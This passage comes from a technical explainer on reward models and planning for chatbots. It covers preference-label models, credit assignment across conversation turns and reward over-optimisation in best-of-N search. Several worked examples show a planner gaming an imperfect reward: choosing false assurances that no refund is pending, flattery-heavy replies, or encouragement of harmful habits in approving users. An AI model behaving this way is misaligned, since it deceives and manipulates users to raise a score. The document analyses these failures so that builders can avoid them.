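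- When Sun and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry did better below about 10%, and the classifiers lost less as errors increased.
- With a fixed level of noise and between 5,000 and 40,000 labels, the classifiers did better at every size.

Error rates in human preference labels often exceed 10%, so these results favour classification for picking a single reply. But best-of-500 selection tests only the ranking, and a planner also depends on how far apart the scores are.

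### Why a planner needs the size of differences

Suppose reply A leads to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0 with equal probability, and reply B always leads to a state worth 0.4. A is better, with an average of 0.5. A reward model that scores the three states 1, 0 and 0.7 ranks them correctly, but a planner using it would choose B.

The classification score changes the size of the differences between replies. For example, if three equally common kinds of reply have Bradley-Terry scores of 0, 1 and 3, their chances of beating a randomly chosen opponent are 27%, 45% and 78%, which give classification scores of −0.98, −0.20 and 1.25. The order stays the same, but the gaps shrink from 1 and 2 to 0.78 and 1.45, and the second shrinks more than the first. A different mix of opponents would change these results.

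Reward differences from a Bradley-Terry model are more useful to a planner if the model's assumptions hold. Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss approaches the true reward, up to an added constant, as the number of labels grows. But with thousands of embedding dimensions, the proven convergence rate is far too slow to help in practice.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model learns the size of differences between items by correlating the true and predicted gaps across random pairs, ignoring which item is better. A correlation of 0 means the model has learned nothing about size, and 1 is ideal. In simulations with 50 correctly labelled pairs, Bradley-Terry reached 0.53.

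Their own method also uses the time a rater takes to answer, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. It sorts each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. Sorting within each rater prevents a habitually quick rater from appearing to have strong preferences about everything. The correlation rose to 0.67. When the simulated choices and times were noisier, it rose from 0.50 to 0.56. The response times were simulated, and in real conversations they would also depend on how much text the rater had to read, but a builder who pays raters can record them at almost no cost.

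### Constants that comparisons leave undetermined

A planner can't use reward differences within each context to compare different contexts, even if those differences are accurate. The arbitrary constant c(x) described earlier cancels out of every within-context comparison, so more labels of this kind can't help.

Suppose the toy embedding has a third number that is 1 in conversations about tax and 0 in all others. In any comparison within one context, both replies have the same third number, so the third entry of z₁ − z₂ is zero. Each training update changes the weights by this difference times the step size and the surprise, so the third weight keeps its starting value however many labels are used.

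A linear model usually starts with zero weights, so the constant would stay at zero. Leaving it there also means guessing that tax conversations are as good as any others with the same solution and flattery. A neural network starts with random weights, and each update changes weights that affect every context, so it can end up with a different constant for each subject.

Now give tax conversations a constant of +3, so the score is

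0.8 × solution + 0.4 × flattery + 3 × tax

Every same-context comparison comes out as before, so testing on held-out same-context pairs does not detect the change. But suppose a user wants a refund for a broken lamp, and the planner compares two replies. The first explains how to claim the money and leads to (0.9, 0.1), which scores 0.76. The second mentions that a refund might matter for the user's tax return and leads to (0.3, 0.1), which scores 0.28 if the conversation stays on the lamp but 3.28 if it turns to tax. The planner chooses the second reply whenever the chance of a turn to tax exceeds 16%, because 0.28 + 0.16 × 3 = 0.76.

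Defining the reward as the change in score from one state to the next, as SCOPE does, would not prevent this, because both replies start from the same state and the planner subtracts the same starting score from each.

Statisticians describe the problem with a graph that has a point for each item and a line for each comparison. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that the data can determine the scores only if the graph is connected and the analyst fixes one overall constant. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends fixing this constant by making the scores add up to zero, which gives the smallest total variance. But this removes only the constant shared by all items. If raters compare replies only within the same context, the graph has a disconnected part for each context, and each part has its own constant.

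Embeddings partly connect the separate groups of comparisons, because refund pairs and tax pairs both help determine the weight on the solution. This works if a solution is worth the same in both contexts, but it can't reveal the effect of the subject itself. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example that data comparing poems with poems and code with code provide no basis for comparing a poem with code.

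With classification, the constants are no longer arbitrary, but the scores don't distinguish good situations from bad ones, which a planner needs them to do. Every same-context pair contains one winner and one loser, so the average reply wins half the time in every context. If the embedding encodes the context, the classifier learns to score an average reply the same whether the user is satisfied or angry and about to leave.

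### Comparisons and ratings that fix the constants

Comparing conversations from different contexts can determine the constants. With a constant of +3 on tax, the model predicts that a tax conversation will beat an equally good refund conversation 95% of the time, since σ(3) = 0.95. If raters choose each one half the time, training lowers the weight on tax by an average of 0.45 times the step size per comparison. About 100 comparisons between evenly matched conversations are enough to estimate one constant with a standard error of 0.2. Raters need a question that makes sense across subjects, such as "Which user got closer to what they wanted?"

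Sun and colleagues found that comparing replies to different prompts also produced better reward models than comparing replies to the same prompt, across both datasets, all six LLMs and three training methods. This is partly because replies to different prompts usually differ more in quality, which makes the labels more accurate. For example, if the true rewards of replies to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the raters choose the better reply about 67% of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts, so that the overall standard deviation is 2, they choose the better reply about 78% of the time when comparing across prompts.

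To check this explanation, Sun and colleagues generated ten replies to each prompt and built two kinds of same-prompt pairs. When they paired the two middle-ranked replies, same-prompt training often produced a model that was useless for choosing replies, and adding comparisons across prompts helped a lot. When they paired the best reply with the worst, cross-prompt comparisons lost most of their advantage. Randomly chosen pairs were about as similar in quality as the middle-ranked pairs, so the middle-ranked results are closer to what normal practice would produce.

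These tests ranked replies to a single prompt, and a wrong constant doesn't change that ranking. They therefore measured the benefit of more accurate labels but not of correct constants, which matters more to a planner. The labels also came from existing reward models rather than people.

Ratings are the other remedy. SCOPE doesn't have the problem of free constants, because its labels are numbers that mean the same in every context. A builder with mostly preference pairs can ask raters to score a smaller set of conversations from many contexts and minimise

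Bradley-Terry loss + α × (a × r(z) + b − y)²

where y is the rating and α sets how much the ratings count. The numbers a and b convert the score to the rating scale. Training fits them too, but they must be the same for every context, or b would bring the free constants back.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model trained on ratings first and then on comparisons. In the first stage, a linear layer learns to predict several ratings for each reply. The builder then freezes the LLM and that layer, and trains a small network with the Bradley-Terry loss to combine the predicted ratings into one score. The ratings put replies on a common scale, and the comparisons determine how much each rating counts. This method also suits frozen embeddings, since the second stage trains only the small network.

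### When preferences go in a circle

Giving each response a single score can't represent some preferences. In the earlier example of three styles, two-thirds of people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so Bradley-Terry could only predict a tie for every pair.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a vector. In its simplest form, their General Preference Model gives each reply two numbers, (a, b), and computes the log-odds that people prefer reply i to reply j as

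s(i, j) = aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

Swapping the replies reverses the sign of s, as it should. If b is 1 for every reply, the formula becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is Bradley-Terry. In general, s equals the product of the two vectors' lengths times the sine of the angle from the first to the second. If the vectors for A, B and C have length 0.89 and point at 0°, 120° and 240°, each reply beats the next one round the circle with log-odds of 0.69, or a probability of 67%, as in the data.

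The full model uses longer vectors and sums several such terms, with weights that depend on the prompt. It needs only one vector per reply, so comparing K replies takes K runs of the network. A model that reads two replies together needs on the order of K² runs.

Zhang and colleagues built circular preferences from a dataset that scores replies separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, while Bradley-Terry predicted between 50% and 63%. Because they built the circles deliberately, the result shows that the model can represent circular preferences, but not how often real preferences are circular.

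On RewardBench, which tests more ordinary preferences, the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a two-billion-parameter LLM, but only from 90.6% to 91.9% with an eight-billion-parameter one. These figures use the vector length that scored best on RewardBench itself, so they slightly overstate the new model's performance.

The gains were less clear when Zhang and colleagues used the reward models to train chatbots. In one comparison, after three rounds of training with the smaller reward models, the chatbot trained with the new model had a win rate of 45.6% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 42.1% for the one trained with Bradley-Terry. The first chatbot's answers were about 17% longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower than the second's, at 36.1% compared with 40.0%.

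This model is also hard to use in a planner, which needs one number per state to add up over turns. Zhang and colleagues get one by averaging a reply's log-odds of being preferred to each of a set of opponents. With one reply of each style, all three averages are zero, the same tie that Bradley-Terry gives. If the LLM writes two A-style replies, one B and one C, then C has the highest average because it beats A. The planner would choose C only because A was common among the candidates. When circular preferences come from combining people with different tastes, it makes more sense to find out which taste the current user has.

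### Learning a score for each user

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, add a second vector to the reward model's input. This vector, h, describes the user, so the score becomes r(z, h). The method infers h from a few of the user's own choices:

1. A frozen LLM computes embeddings for both replies in each pair the user has judged.
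2. An encoder network combines these pairs and their labels into a probability distribution over possible values of h.
3. The reward model draws a value of h from that distribution, attaches it to the embedding of a new reply and computes a score.
4. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty that keeps the distribution close to a fixed starting distribution.

The penalty discourages the encoder from inferring too much about a user from weak evidence. Training doesn't require predefined user types or personal details, but the data must record which labels came from the same person.

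A few choices can be enough to identify a new user's group if the groups' tastes are distinct. In the earlier example, 60% of users like short answers and 40% like long ones. Suppose everyone picks the length they like 90% of the time. A new user who picks the long answer twice then has a 98% chance of being in the group that likes long answers.

Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who judged replies by different criteria.

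| Simulated users | Language model | Bradley-Terry | Variational Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (helpfulness or honesty) | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two (helpfulness or honesty) | Llama-2-7B | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Four (one criterion each) | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Poddar and colleagues removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so the Bradley-Terry results had to be close to 50%. Real users agree on many things, so the average gain would be smaller. The Llama-2 figures come from a single run. Although the user vector came from frozen embeddings, they fine-tuned the LLM in the reward model, so the results don't show how well the method works when every embedding stays frozen.

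Each user's scores can also be shifted by a different constant without changing the predicted choices. For example, rewards of 100 and 50 for two replies predict the same choice as rewards of 50 and 0. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned scores varied widely in scale between users. They therefore replace a state's raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other states in the data, so all scores lie between 0 and 1.

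This matters when one chatbot trains on the rewards of many users. A planner that keeps h the same throughout a conversation compares states only for one user, so that user's constant cancels. The constant for tax doesn't cancel, even after the scores are converted to probabilities, because the other states in the data include conversations on other subjects. Averaging probabilities also distorts the size of differences, as the classification score does. A planner can therefore use the raw scores if the builder has fixed the constants for different contexts.

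A new user has no labelled pairs, so we have to either start the reward model from the average taste or ask the user some questions. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues chose the questions expected to reveal the most about h and needed about half as many questions to reach the same performance. Asking users to compare replies is easier to justify for an assistant they use every day than for one that handles a single refund request.

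What the labels measure matters more when scores are personal. Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits only in the 2% of simulated users who approved of the encouragement. A reward model with a user vector could learn the same distinction from approval ratings, which would improve its average accuracy. Limits on harm therefore belong in a separate score that doesn't depend on h.

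## Turning a conversation score into a reward for each turn

Many labels apply to a whole conversation, such as a rating the user leaves at the end or a choice between two long branches. The planner adds up rewards turn by turn, so the builder has to convert one score into a reward for each turn. Working out how much each step contributed to a later result is called credit assignment. When the only reward arrives at the end, a learning method can give the last step too much credit or the key earlier decisions too little, as *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) points out.

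In a five-turn refund conversation, the chatbot might ask for the order number in turn 1, then check details in turns 2 to 4 while the user sees no progress. The refund goes through in turn 5. The question in turn 1 made the refund possible, but the user saw no progress right after it.

### The difference rule

SCOPE's reward model, F, scores a conversation up to any point. For a turn that takes the conversation from state s to state s′, Chen and colleagues set the reward to

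R = F(s′) − F(s)

They describe this as the change in reward that the chosen reply caused, though the user's answer also affects it.

The rule suits labels that accumulate. If F estimates how many tokens the user has written so far and rises from 40 to 65, the turn's reward is 25, the number of tokens the user added. A satisfaction score doesn't accumulate, because it can fall as well as rise. With this score, a turn gets a positive reward if the conversation improves, a negative one if it gets worse, and zero if a good conversation stays equally good.

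Write F₀ for the score at the start and F₁ to F₅ for the scores after each of five turns. Without discounting, the rewards add up to

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + (F₃ − F₂) + (F₄ − F₃) + (F₅ − F₄) = F₅ − F₀

Every score between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, leaving the final score minus F₀. F₀ is the same for every candidate reply, so the planner picks the reply with the highest expected final score.

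Ignoring the middle of the conversation is right if only the outcome matters. It can be wrong for safety, because a dangerous answer in turn 3 does harm even if the conversation ends harmlessly and its score recovers. A builder can account for that harm by training F to predict the highest harm score reached so far, which never falls.

### What the planner maximises with a discount

With SCOPE's discount factor, γ = 0.9, the scores in the middle no longer cancel completely. F₁ enters the total once with weight 1, in the first turn's reward, and once with weight −0.9, in the second turn's. That leaves 0.1. In general, the score after turn t keeps a weight of γ^(t−1) − γ^t. The last score has no later turn to offset it, so it keeps its full weight of γ⁴. The discounted total is

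0.1 F₁ + 0.09 F₂ + 0.081 F₃ + 0.0729 F₄ + 0.6561 F₅ − F₀

About a third of the weight now falls on the intermediate states, and this can reverse the planner's choice. Suppose path Q is the refund conversation above, which scores nothing until the money arrives. On path P, the chatbot assures the user that everything is being taken care of, and the user is delighted until turn 5, when they learn that nobody has issued a refund.

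| Path | F₀ | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ | F₄ | F₅ | Total without discount | Total with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.688 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.656 |

Path P gains 2 in the first turn, which counts in full, and loses 2 in the fifth turn, which counts at only 66%. The discounted total is positive, so a planner that uses the discount chooses the false assurance.

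The five weights add up to 1. If the user has a 10% chance of leaving after each of the first four turns, the weights are the probabilities that the conversation ends after each of the five turns. The planner then maximises the expected score at the moment the user leaves. That is a sensible goal if users leave at about that rate and their state on leaving is what matters. A builder can measure the rate in logs and set γ to match.

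In Chen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, every conversation ran for five turns, and the evaluation scored the finished conversation. They didn't vary the discount, so we don't know whether SCOPE would have done better without one. Discounting may have little effect for message length, because a path that has many tokens by turn 3 keeps them.

Discounting has the clear benefit of favouring quick solutions. A score that rises from 0 to 1 and stays there is worth 1 if it rises in the first turn and 0.66 if it rises in the fifth. Without a discount, the planner would rank both equally.

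### How this differs from reward shaping

The difference rule resembles potential-based reward shaping, which gives a learning program hints without changing which behaviour is best. Hints can easily go wrong. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) describes early experiments in which a program earned a bonus in one area and lost nothing by leaving, so it kept returning to collect the bonus again. A chatbot that earned a point for every "thank you" might similarly keep prompting the user to say it.

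Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to hints that lack a particular form. The safe form adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the true reward, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that this addition leaves the best policy unchanged. Apart from rescaling the reward, no other change guarantees this without further assumptions about the problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every transformation that preserves the best policies.

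SCOPE's rule departs from the safe form in two ways. There is no separate true reward, so the difference is the whole objective instead of a hint. And the new score has no γ in front of it. Some algebra shows the effect:

F(s′) − F(s) = [γF(s′) − F(s)] + (1 − γ)F(s′)

The term in brackets is the safe form. The remaining term gives the planner 10% of the score of every state it reaches, which is why four pleasant turns helped path P. It also rewards a score that rises and then falls back. If flattery raises the score from 0 to 1 and the effect wears off a turn later, SCOPE's rule gives a total reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while the safe form gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

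The safe form can still favor the worse path when a conversation or a rollout stops after N turns. Grześ shows that the added rewards sum to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The second term is the same for every path, but the first depends on where the path stops. In his example, one ending has a true reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a true reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The worse ending gets the higher total reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1. He notes that the problem also arises in tree search of the kind SCOPE uses, which has to cut off its paths at some depth.

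Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a path stops. This is right for a builder who has a true reward for each turn and uses F only as a hint. Applied to SCOPE, it would remove the final score, which is the thing the builder wants to maximise. If only the ending matters, the simplest choice is to keep SCOPE's rule and set γ to 1. (None of these versions removes the arbitrary constants that same-context comparisons leave.)

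### Learning turn rewards from one rating

The difference rule needs scores for unfinished conversations, but a survey at the end of a session provides only one number. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation with Local Implicit Multimodal Feedback* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes GELI, a method for learning turn rewards from that number. The data were 1,656 recorded video conversations, averaging 31 minutes. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall.

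The first part of GELI trains a reward model so that its turn rewards add up to the session rating. The loss for one conversation is

(session rating − sum of r(sₜ, aₜ) over all turns)²

where aₜ is what the speaker says in turn t and sₜ is the conversation before it. Scoring every turn of a half-hour conversation at each training step would be expensive, so they estimate the sum from a random sample of turns, a method called randomized return decomposition.

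Many different sets of turn rewards can add up to the same conversation score. Suppose that every logged conversation in which the chatbot asks for an order number ends in a refund, and no other conversation does. The model can fit the ratings by giving all the credit to the question, all of it to the refund, or half to each. Adding conversations in which the chatbot asked but the refund failed would remove this ambiguity. The ratings would depend on whether the refund succeeded, so the best fit would give all the credit to the refund and none to the question.

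Lee, Park and colleagues compared this with two older ways of dividing a rating. IRCR gives every turn the same share, including turns that made things worse. RUDDER trains a model to predict the final result from the conversation so far and credits each turn with the change in that prediction. This is the difference rule again, except that F now predicts the ending instead of scoring the conversation as it stands. If conversations usually have a 50% chance of ending in a refund, and those in which the chatbot asks for the order number have an 80% chance, the turn that asks for it gets a reward of 0.3 immediately.

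RUDDER's advantage depends on good forecasts, but here its mean squared error was 286, worse than the 245 from always guessing the average rating. IRCR's error was 394. Randomized return decomposition's error was 172, about 30% lower than guessing the average. But its turn rewards were nearly flat, with a variance of 0.023, and hardly differed between remarks that made the listener look pleased and remarks that didn't.

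The second part of GELI addresses this by using the listener's facial expressions. An image classifier labels each remark 1 if the listener then looks positive and 0 otherwise. The reward model learns to predict these labels from the text while also fitting the session ratings. Once trained, the reward model doesn't need a camera. The variance of the turn rewards rose to 0.078, while the error on session ratings rose only slightly, to 177.

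Lee, Park and colleagues then trained Llama 2, an LLM from Meta, to maximise each reward, and crowd workers judged its replies. The table covers four of the eight criteria and shows how often the workers said a reply met each one.

| Reward used in training | Positive | Interesting | Would use again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama 2) | 27% | 24% | 28% | 80% |
| Session ratings only | 16% | 18% | 11% | 69% |
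| Faces only | 25% | 19% | 26% | 90% |
| Both (GELI) | 44% | 38% | 42% | 81% |

Training on the divided session rating alone made the chatbot worse than no training. On a second set of conversations, it also cut the share of raters who would use the chatbot again from 66% to 30%, while the share was 70% with GELI. A builder who has only session ratings and trains on them this way risks the same result.

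The evidence for the combined method is weaker than it looks in the table. Each reward model and chatbot comes from a single training run, and the score of 44% has a standard deviation of 12 points. The raters also gave the real human replies only 17% on "would use again", less than they gave the original Llama 2, perhaps because transcribed speech full of "uh huh" reads badly. Most importantly for a planner, the raters judged single replies, so the study doesn't show that any conversation ended better.

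Facial expressions also show only the immediate reaction. Users rarely smile when asked for an order number, so this part of the reward would give no credit to the question in turn 1. *EIBench* (2026) uses a similar signal, the emotional state of a simulated user, which the simulator updates after every reply. It rewards turns that leave the user less upset or more willing to engage, regardless of how the conversation ends.

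*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback via Large Language Model Multimodal Reward Decomposition* (2025), a successor to GELI, uses a frozen LLM to read the transcript and divide the session rating among the turns. One version also gives the LLM written descriptions of the speakers' pitch, gaze and facial expressions. A small reward model then learns to reproduce the LLM's division. In human evaluations, this method produced better conversations than earlier ways of dividing the rating. An LLM that reads the whole refund conversation can detect that turn 5 depended on turn 1. But it assigns credit in hindsight from a single outcome, so it may credit a question that sounds important even if the refund would have gone through without it.

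### Comparing single turns and whole conversations

Preference labels raise the same choice between judging turns and judging conversations. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, collected both kinds for conversations that mix text and images. LLMs with image tools expanded 15,604 opening questions into trees of possible conversations, and people compared branches turn by turn and as wholes. The researchers trained reward models with two versions of the Bradley-Terry loss:

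- *Prefix preference.* Two replies follow exactly the same history, and the model learns which one people preferred at that turn.
- *Chain-based preference.* Two complete conversations share only the opening question, and the model learns which conversation people preferred.

The turn-level model captured people's preferences better. One likely reason is that two whole conversations differ in many ways, but comparing them gives only one label. If five turns contribute equally and independently to the difference in quality, each accounts for only a fifth of its variance, and the label doesn't show which turns mattered.

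Training on labels for whole conversations also helped to predict labels for single turns, and vice versa. Transfer from conversations to turns worked better, which Chen, Hong and colleagues attribute to overall preferences being more stable. The annotation procedure may also have contributed, because raters scored each turn first and based their judgment of the whole conversation on those scores. A rater who sees only the finished conversation might weigh its turns differently.

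In another experiment, they trained on the first few turns and tested on later ones. Accuracy improved as the training data included more turns, but the benefit shrank for turns further ahead. This is a bad sign for a planner meant to extrapolate from short labelled conversations to long ones.

Neither objective reliably credits the order-number question. In a prefix comparison, the rater has to guess where each reply will lead. In a chain comparison, the label reflects the refund, but the model needs many pairs to learn that the question contributed to it. The resulting score also covers the whole conversation, so a planner should apply it once, at the end of a rollout, instead of adding it up over turns.

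*INTERMT* also offers mixed evidence on using LLMs to supply these labels. When Chen, Hong and colleagues asked LLMs such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini which of two turns or conversations people had preferred, average accuracy was 50% to 54% for turns and 51% to 55% for conversations, where guessing would give 50%. The LLMs were much better at finding the steps that fulfilled the user's request, scoring up to 4.38 out of 5 when an LLM compared their answers with human ones. So an LLM may be able to identify the turn that mattered even if it can't accurately rate the conversation. Newer LLMs may do better at both tasks, and text without images may be easier.

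### When the cause lies several turns back

Methods that train a chatbot have to credit the right turn, because they make the credited replies more likely. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes what happens when they use only the final result. The standard method runs several conversations from one prompt and gives every turn of a conversation the same credit:

(its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

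If two conversations out of four succeed, every turn in those two gets +1, even turns with mistakes the chatbot later corrected. If all four succeed, every turn gets 0 and the chatbot learns nothing from them.

A planner depends less on assigning credit to the right turn. It adds up the rewards along each path, so without a discount the refund conversation gets the same total whether it earns its point in turn 1 or turn 5. The rollout still has to reach turn 5, and the simulated chatbot has to use the order number along the way.

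Both can fail. With a search depth of three, a rollout stops while the score is still zero, so the question looks worthless. Chen and colleagues found that SCOPE's results stopped improving at a depth of about four turns, but their test conversations lasted only five, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from looking further. Random rollouts can also miss the refund. Suppose the order number helps only if the chatbot follows up correctly in two later turns, and each simulated reply has a one in five chance of being correct. Only 4% of rollouts then reach the refund, and the chance that at least one of three does is about 12%.

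A RUDDER-style forecast helps with both problems because it credits an unfinished conversation for its likely result. The builder labels each part of a logged conversation with the final result and trains F on those labels. In the refund example, F might then be 0.8 as soon as the user supplies the order number, even if the rollout stops there. But the forecast reflects how the old chatbot continued such conversations, so it will undervalue a question whose answer the old chatbot usually ignored.

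Mixing immediate and final rewards is a common compromise in training chatbots. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support, combines each turn's immediate reward with the rewards for the rest of the conversation. It avoids comparing different replies from exactly the same state because the number of simulated conversations needed would grow exponentially with their length.

A builder can still run that comparison for a few important turns. From the state before the order-number question, they can simulate 100 continuations that begin with the question and 100 that begin with an apology. If 70 of the first group and 45 of the second end in a refund, the question's estimated value is about 0.25 higher than the apology's, with a standard error of 0.07. At SCOPE's average speed, 200 rollouts take 36 seconds, which is too slow during a chat but easy beforehand. The estimate's accuracy depends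 on the transition model. Repeating the comparison in text, with an LLM playing the user, would take nearly an hour at the speed of Chen and colleagues' text planner, but it would show whether the advantage also appears in conversations that someone can read.

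## How search selects the reward model's errors

A reward model can be fairly accurate on average and still lead a planner to choose bad replies. The planner sends the reply with the highest predicted score, and a reply is more likely to have that score if the model has overestimated it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

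### How large the overestimate is

Suppose several replies have the same true value, and the reward model's error on each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. The model's score is right on average for any reply chosen in advance, but too high on average for the reply it ranks highest. That reply's expected error is the expected maximum of the draws.

| Replies compared | Expected overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
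|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If every reply has a true value of 0.5 and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of five replies scores 0.62 on average, and the highest-scoring of a thousand scores 0.82.

Here the overestimate does no damage, because all the replies are equally good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider replies whose true rewards also vary normally, with errors that are independent of them. On average, the real share of a reply's apparent advantage is then

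Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)]

If the replies' true quality and the reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of five replies appears 0.16 better than average but is only 0.08 better. A perfect scorer would pick a reply that is 0.12 better. If the errors' standard deviation rises to 0.3, the chosen reply appears 0.37 better than average but is only 0.04 better. A planner may often face errors this large relative to the differences in quality, since one LLM's five replies to the same message can be similarly good.

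In both cases, comparing more replies still raises the true reward, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out that independent normal errors can't explain the declines in their experiments, so something else must be wrong with the scores.

### The toy planner's mistake

In the toy example, the errors depend on what the reply contains. Take the fitted weights from earlier, 0.8 for the solution and 0.4 for flattery, where the correct ones are 1 and 0. The planner compares two replies:

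| Reply | Solution | Flattery | True reward | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.04 | +0.74 |

The search chooses B and loses 0.7 of true reward. In real conversations, the embedding's values ranged from 0 to 1. A transition model can still predict a flattery value of 2.0, which is far outside that range.

A reply with B's solution value can beat A only if its flattery exceeds 1.6. If its flattery is within the normal range, the model ranks A higher, so a test on ordinary conversations could miss the problem. The search reveals it by finding an extreme value. Extreme flattery may also be easier to find than a good solution, because a reply can always contain another compliment, while a solution can't be more than complete. Wang and colleagues argue similarly that, in training, superficial features that raise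 the score are easier to produce than better reasoning.

### How more candidates can lower the true reward

A decline can happen without a wrong weight if the reward model badly overrates a few replies. Suppose 99% of an LLM's replies have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them exactly. The other 1% are worthless but contain something the reward model overrates, so it scores them just above 1.

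Best-of-N sampling draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest score. A single overrated reply among the N is enough to win, so the expected true reward is

0.99^N × N/(N + 1)

The first factor is the chance that no overrated reply appears, and the second is the expected maximum of N ordinary rewards.

| N | Chance of choosing an overrated reply | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
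| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The score never falls, but the true reward peaks at about ten replies and then drops sharply. The reward model is the same in every row, with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on an ordinary reply.

### Measured over-optimisation curves

To measure such curves, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of six billion parameters. This model labelled the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected replies with the smaller models and scored the selected replies with the gold model.

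They measured the strength of selection by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen replies has moved from the LLM's usual replies. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N. If d is its square root, the gain in gold reward follows

R = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly it reverses. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Since d is 0.90 for N = 5, 2.43 for N = 1,000 and 3.16 for N = 60,000, reaching the far side of a peak can take a lot of sampling. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, then ran the test at 60,000 to check its predictions, and it did well.

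Reward models trained on more pairs gave better gold scores and less over-optimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 pairs did little better than chance. Increasing the LLM's size from 1.2 billion to six billion parameters didn't delay over-optimisation. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the larger LLM gained less from selection.

In these experiments, the gold model defined the true reward and labelled every pair without noise, so the declines came from the small models' failure to reproduce the gold model's judgments.

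Khalaf and colleagues show that a few scoring errors can be enough to make best-of-N choose worse replies at large N. They took 60,000 replies to one summarisation prompt and made the proxy score equal the true reward, except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The true reward of the chosen reply eventually fell as N grew. From about N = 50, a tuned rule that sometimes picked a lower-scoring reply achieved 10% more reward than best-of-N. They also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with either no wrong labels or 25% wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each. In some of these runs, the true reward also rose and then fell as N grew.

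Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the true reward can change as search against an imperfect score increases: it can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Their theorem that best-of-N allows at most one change of direction for any bounded true reward is too strong as worded. Suppose a reply is worth 1 if its score lies between the median and the top tenth, or in the top thousandth, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.40 for one draw, 0.61 for three, 0.07 for thirty and 0.63 for a thousand, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds for best-of-N if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases. This condition may often be nearly true, but a builder who looks for a single peak is relying on it.

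Whether heavy selection helps can depend on the quality of the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had Phi-3-Mini, a small LLM, answer maths questions and used each of four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the LLM's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (harder problems) |
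|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

The uncertainty is about one point for GSM8K and four for MATH. With OASST, accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell as the number of answers grew. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which proposes a more cautious selection rule, reports the same pattern on GSM8K. The other three models still improved accuracy at 8,192 answers, although accuracy could have been higher with fewer answers.

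### How much selection the labels can support

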